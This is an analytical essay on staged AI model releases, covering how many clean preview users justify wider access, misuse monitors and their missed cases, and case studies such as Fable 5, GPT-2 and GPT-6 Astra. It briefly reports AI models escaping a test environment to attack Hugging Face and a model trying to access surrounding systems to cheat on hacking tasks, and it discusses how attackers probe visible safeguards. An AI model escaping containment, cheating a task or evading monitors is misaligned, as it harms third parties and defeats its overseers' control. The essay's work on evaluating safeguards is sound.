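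Even then, the developer sees the 270 cases the monitor caught but not the 30 it missed. Only about 1 unflagged conversation in 10 million would be a missed case, so reviewing 100,000 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding one. Reviewers would be more likely to find one by looking at conversations that scored just below the threshold, but they would still miss any that looked harmless to the monitor.

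Glasswing's participants were also unusual users. Classifiers monitored their conversations for misuse without blocking them, according to *Project Glasswing*, an unofficial summary of the model's safety report. That is a good way to collect data, but the participants were searching for vulnerabilities, as attackers also do. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of legitimate security work and 0.01% of everything else. If 90% of preview conversations concern security, it wrongly flags 18% of all preview conversations. If perhaps 0.1% of public conversations concern security, it wrongly flags only 0.03% of all public conversations. The developer can correct for the difference if it knows the share of security conversations in each group, but the uncorrected preview rate would be 600 times too high for the public.

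### What doesn't transfer from the weaker model

A wide release of a weaker model gives a better picture of how the public behaves, but some of what the developer learns applies only to that model. A linear probe reads one model's internal activity, so the developer has to train a new one for the next model. The stronger model may also produce outputs that were rare in the monitor's training data. Willison quotes an Anthropic experiment in which Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Logs from an Opus model would therefore contain few successful exploits to train a monitor on.

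The attackers also change when the model is stronger. An attacker with money and expertise has little reason to spend weeks getting past the safeguards of a model that can't help much. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected the value of the model's abilities to motivate many adversaries to get around its safeguards. Sensitivity measured on the weaker model's attackers could therefore overestimate how well monitoring detects the stronger model's attackers.

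Attackers also learn from how a safeguard responds. In a statement relayed by Willison, Anthropic explained that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic had hidden one of Fable 5's safeguards for this reason, then decided that users should be able to see it. A sensitivity estimate from a silent test may not hold once the monitor starts blocking people and they can try again.

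*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an automatic alarm for traffic that no longer resembles the data used to set up a classifier. The alarm went off after the change in 91.5% of 800 test runs, and in 5.6% of comparison runs where nothing had changed. Such an alarm could warn a developer that the false-positive rate measured in a preview is out of date, but it would be much less likely to detect a new kind of misuse that makes up 100 conversations in 100 million.

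### What Anthropic reported learning

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, gives no figures for how well the monitors detected misuse. It is mostly about software flaws, and reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones and that checking and fixing flaws had become harder than finding them.

Glasswing measured the precision of the model's own reports of flaws in open-source software. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 reports that the model had rated as serious, and 1,587 of them (90.6%) described real flaws. This measurement was possible because real flaws were common and an expert could confirm each one, whereas severe misuse by vetted partners is rare and experts could not confirm every case.

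Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that the company withheld details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic's reason is that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. That is a convincing reason to withhold details of the flaws, but it would be a weaker reason to withhold a monitor's overall error rates.

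The update also said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. Anthropic repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it announced about 150 more participating organisations. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough for general use. The launch announcement supports this with results from directed testing but doesn't report how much real misuse the safeguards on Opus 4.7 had caught or missed. Experience with Opus 4.7 may well have helped, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

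Anthropic compensated for some of this uncertainty by accepting more false positives. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) quotes a company executive as saying that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. On average, the classifiers sent requests to the weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. Soon afterwards, the Amazon report led to the revised classifier described earlier, which flagged even more harmless requests.

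Wide use then helped reduce the false positives. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, which frustrated people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how often it missed such requests.

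## When does preview evidence justify wider access?

In staged widening, a developer raises the number of users in steps, rather than going from a few thousand to everyone at once, and decides at each step whether to continue. If no severe misuse is detected in one stage, the developer can use the rule of three to judge what that implies about the next.

If n users produce no misuse, the rate could still be about 3/n. In a next stage with ten times as many users, the expected number of cases could therefore be as high as:

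10n × 3/n = 30

The n cancels out, so a tenfold step has the same upper limit whether it starts from 3,000 users or 300,000. Each clean stage does lower the limit on the rate:

| Users in a clean stage | Limit on the rate | Cases this allows in a stage ten times as large | Cases this allows among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 120,000 |
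| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 12,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 30 | 1,200 |

Suppose a developer will tolerate spam from 1 user in 1,000, account theft by 1 in 10,000, targeted fraud by 1 in 100,000 and working help with a biological weapon for 1 in a billion. Clean stages of 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 users would rule out intolerable rates of spam, account theft and fraud in turn. But 3 million clean users would only show that the rate for weapons is below 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the tolerable rate. Ruling out an intolerable rate would take 3 billion clean users, more than twice as many users as ChatGPT has.

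Staging can still reduce the damage from misuse that a small preview misses. If one user in a million commits a certain fraud each week, launching immediately to 1.2 billion people would lead to about 1,200 cases in the first week. A developer that paused at 3 million users would see about three cases in a week and could stop the rollout before the other 1,197 happened. Smaller steps reduce the damage further. Doubling from n users adds only n more, so the limit is three cases instead of the 30 for a tenfold step, but getting from 3,000 to 3 million users takes ten doublings instead of three tenfold steps.

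The table treats every stage as a random sample of the public. If vetting removed 99% of would-be misusers from the first stage, the upper limit on their share of the public would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and a second stage of 30,000 unvetted people could contain 3,000 misusers instead of 30. Dropping the vetting can increase the number of misusers more than adding users does, so a developer has a good reason not to do both in the same step.

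### Misuse that takes time to surface

Victims' reports of fraud can arrive after a stage has ended. If every case takes at least eight weeks to come to light, a four-week stage yields no evidence about fraud. If access grew tenfold each week, the system would reach 3 million users in the fourth week, before the developer had heard about any fraud from the first week.

In practice delays vary. Suppose that cases happen evenly through a stage of T weeks and that each undiscovered case has the same chance of surfacing every week, with an average delay of d weeks. The share that the developer knows about by the end of the stage is:

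share discovered = 1 − (d/T) × (1 − e^(−T/d))

For 3,000 users and an average delay of eight weeks:

| Length of the stage | Share of cases discovered | Users the evidence is worth | Limit on the rate per user over the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6% | 180 | 1 in 60 |
| 4 weeks | 21% | 640 | 1 in 210 |
| 26 weeks | 70% | 2,110 | 1 in 700 |

The developer can recover the lost evidence by waiting before it adds users. For example, it could run a stage for four weeks, hold the number of users steady for another 16 weeks, and base its decision only on what happened in the first four weeks. That is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months, so a developer might reasonably wait only for the kinds of misuse that surface late. It may not need to wait for requests for help with a nerve agent, which can trigger a classifier within seconds.

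A developer can learn from others that its own systems have done damage. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly learned of this only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Newsbricks' *GPT-6 Astra Delayed as Jensen Huang Declares AGI Has arrived*.

### Checking the results every day

A developer that checks its data constantly may stop when the results happen to look good, as with the estimates of unseen failures described earlier. A standard test with a 5% error rate is designed for a single look at the data. Five evenly spaced looks as the data accumulate raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and ten looks raise it to 19%. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain.

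If a developer plans to widen access after 3,000 clean users in a row and to give up at the first case, it can check every hour without this problem, because one case ends the test. But a developer that finds a case will more likely fix something and restart the count. If the fixes don't work and the true rate stays at 1 in 1,000, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean users. Over ten attempts, the chance of this happening at least once is 40%.

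Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use tests that remain valid whenever the tester stops. The idea is to bet against a hypothesis with play money. The tester starts with a stake of 1, and each observation multiplies it:

new stake = old stake × (chance of the observation under the alternative ÷ its chance under the hypothesis)

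If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20, regardless of why they checked then.

A developer could use such a bet to test the hypothesis that at least 1 user in 1,000 is a misuser, with 1 in 2,000 as the alternative. Each clean user multiplies the stake by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each misuser halves it. If no misusers appear, the stake reaches 20 after about 6,000 users, twice the sample that the rule of three requires. Each misuser found adds about 1,400 users to that number, but the developer can continue the test after finding one without invalidating the result.

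Zhou and colleagues designed their method for auditors who choose each test in light of earlier results. They test two opposing hypotheses. One is that the system performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a minimum size. The other is that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find a group on which it doesn't. Rejecting the second hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that passing amounts to general robustness only if the strategy is sure to find a failing group eventually whenever one exists. They warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit.

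In some auditing experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion. This is possible when the auditor can find a group of inputs on which the system often fails. The method doesn't help with misuse by one user in a million, because a group that small would normally fall below the test's minimum group size, and neither of the test's hypotheses would cover it.

### Two harms with the same expected loss

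Whether a clean preview justifies wider access also depends on how much the first case of misuse would cost. Suppose a developer has run a clean preview with 3,000 users, wants to admit 30,000 more, and values their access at $5 each, or $150,000 in total. It is considering two kinds of misuse. One is a $1,000 fraud, which it can refund, and the other is a $10 billion catastrophe.

| | Petty fraud | Catastrophe |
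|---|---|---|
| Damage per case | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| Best guess of the rate before the preview | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Expected loss among 30,000 users, before the preview | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected loss after 3,000 clean users | about $9,700 | about $299,910 |

The calculation uses a Beta(1, 99) prior for the fraud and a Beta(0.01, 10 million) prior for the catastrophe. Before the preview, the expected loss from either kind of misuse is twice the benefit of widening access, so widening looks like a bad idea. The clean preview reverses the decision for the fraud but reduces the expected loss from the catastrophe by only $90. If the developer had started with a guess of 1 in 10 billion, widening would have been worthwhile in both cases, even without the preview.

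This result depends on the developer believing that the catastrophe would be rare even if it were possible. If the developer instead believed that either nobody would attempt the misuse or at least 1 user in 1,000 would, seeing no misuse among 3,000 users would be strong evidence that nobody would. Some dangers may be like this, such as a flaw that ordinary users could easily turn into a serious attack, but deliberate weapons assistance probably isn't.

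The two harms also differ in whether the developer can correct a mistake after widening access. If the fraud is more common than expected, the developer will see several cases among the 30,000, refund the victims and change its safeguards, so it can treat wider access as an experiment and limit the losses. But the first catastrophe would cause the $10 billion loss before the developer could learn from it. A clean preview can therefore support wider access where harms are small, frequent and reversible, but the developer needs other evidence where even one case would be intolerable.

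### Can the developer take access back?

Stopping after a bad stage works only if the developer can withdraw the model. When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can suspend them, change the filters or shut the model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compare two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of real people. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion after a beta test. As far as is known, the test didn't include expert attempts to produce such images. Users could easily switch off the model's safety filter. Within weeks, a technique called DreamBooth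 let people adapt the model to a particular person using three to five photographs, and others built simple apps on top of such tools.

A larger beta test wouldn't have revealed this misuse, because much of it depended on tools that appeared after the release. Comparing OpenAI with Stability AI doesn't isolate the effect of publishing weights, though, because OpenAI had also removed sexual images from its training data, while Stability AI's data contained many.

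A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can revoke access, but it cannot take back everything people obtained through the model. Closing an account stops a fraudster from using the model, but someone who has already received a working exploit or a weapon design still has it.

### GPT-2 and the absence of observed misuse

OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 is an early case of a developer citing a lack of observed misuse when it widened access. Over nine months, the company published the weights of increasingly large versions and watched for problems between releases. It called this "staged release". Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed in the strength of the model rather than the number of users.

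When OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also admitted it couldn't be aware of every threat, and reported research in which outside experts had adapted GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI therefore treated this lack of strong evidence as one consideration among several, which was reasonable.

The record was weak evidence because OpenAI had no logs of what people did with their copies of the smaller versions, and those versions may have been too weak to be worth misusing. It still had some value, since nine months is long enough for many kinds of misuse to surface, and anyone could download the smaller versions, so vetting hadn't kept misusers out. The final step also couldn't be undone. The decision was easier to defend because the likely harms, such as spam and misleading text, were mostly of the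 smaller kind.

### GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how OpenAI now widens access to a much more dangerous model. On 7 August, the company announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it began the release two days later. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

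OpenAI restricted which functions people could use as well as who had access. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Other organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, got Astra on 3 September without its most advanced cyber functions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get a version with added safeguards "in the coming days".

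The restrictions on cyber functions lasted much longer than the planned wait for subscribers. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI was still extending early access for defensive work to more organisations and individual researchers on 5 November. OpenAI also planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra, from its first selected customers to the rest of their access tier over the following weeks.

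OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the decision to release on evaluations, attacks by testers and stronger safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's own refusals, which classifiers and account monitoring supplement. In another test, models faced very hard hacking tasks where accessing surrounding systems was a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access those systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

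OpenAI didn't cite customers' experience with Astra, and could hardly have done so at the start of the release. It announced the next step before the first had produced any results. A stage lasting a few days might reveal a crash or a filter that blocks too much, but it would reveal few kinds of fraud or intrusion. The first stage seems to have been meant mainly to give defenders a head start. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likewise describes its purpose as letting businesses address vulnerabilities.

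OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted internal use, before more employees could use Astra as a coding agent. According to the card, experience from this period shaped the monitoring that OpenAI later applied to customers. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that, in its tests of whether Astra follows safety rules, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a preview that finds no severe misuse.

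### Estimates of harm by type of release

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate how much cybercrime a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add in a year under different types of release:

| Type of release | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
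| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for trusted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides it among ten kinds of attack. It then assumes that public access to the model would add between 2% and 20% more attempts of each kind, and multiplies these by a success rate and the damage per success. For other types of release, it scales the result by exposure, which is the harm as a percentage of the harm under public access. Under trusted access, exposure is higher for states (9%) than for unskilled criminals (0.1%) because states can more easily pose as legitimate customers.

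On these figures, moving from trusted users to the filtered public version would multiply the harm by more than 120. The estimate for trusted access is low because the preview keeps attackers out. That supports using the preview to limit exposure, but it is no reason to expect the public version to be equally safe.

The researchers stress that their numbers are illustrations, which rely on their own guesses about exposure and leave out the model's benefits to defenders. Most of the $67.9 billion estimate has little to do with what made Mythos Preview unusual. About 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, and the researchers calculate that even a model that couldn't complete their reference test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would add about $50 billion.

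The conclusion about trusted access is especially sensitive to how well vetting works. Anterola and colleagues compare each estimate with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from a California law that applies it to single incidents. Their estimate for trusted access is about a third of that, so it would exceed $1 billion if vetting let through slightly more than three times as much harm as they assume. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They want independent auditors to check this by measuring how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often attackers get past the monitoring and how often attackers steal accounts.

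### What the rules ask for

Developers' safety frameworks mostly define which capabilities require stronger safeguards. In the wording that Anterola and colleagues compare, OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's concern the expected harm it would add. A preview without incidents doesn't establish either. Anthropic's framework calls for "a compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. A developer could include a clean preview in such an argument, but a preview with a few thousand vetted users would add very little.

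The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing staged access. Its examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first and expanding it gradually based on monitoring after release. Staging is therefore an accepted way to reduce risk, but the code doesn't specify how many users without detected misuse, or how many weeks, would justify the next step. California's SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so it can't enforce a standard for previews unless the developer has set one.

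### Three views of staged widening

OpenAI has argued since 2022 that gradual deployment is a way to learn, and its use of internal experience with Astra fits that view. Critics can reply that this learning requires something to go wrong and someone to notice, which is too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. OpenAI's practice partly addresses this objection, since it withheld Astra's most dangerous functions from most users while it learned about the rest.

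A more modest view is that staged release is useful mainly when a model is much stronger than its predecessors and the developer's testing, jailbreak resistance or monitoring is weak. If a model is barely more capable than those already available, an attacker gains little from it, so a restricted stage prevents little. Staging also adds little if all three safeguards are strong. There is still reason to stage releases when it seems unnecessary, because a developer whose tests missed a danger won't know that its safeguards are weak, and several small advances can add up to a large one.

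Others want evidence from directed testing before access widens. Kamachee and colleagues call for effective safeguards before a developer publishes the weights of a capable video model, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, so that outsiders can judge decisions such as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

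The best reply is that directed tests also miss things, particularly when testers have only a few days, and that delay also harms people. Schneier himself points out that about 50 large companies lack the expertise to check medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software, and he wants more specialists to have access. A developer could give these specialists access before the public gets it, as long as it doesn't treat their good behaviour as evidence of how everyone else would behave.
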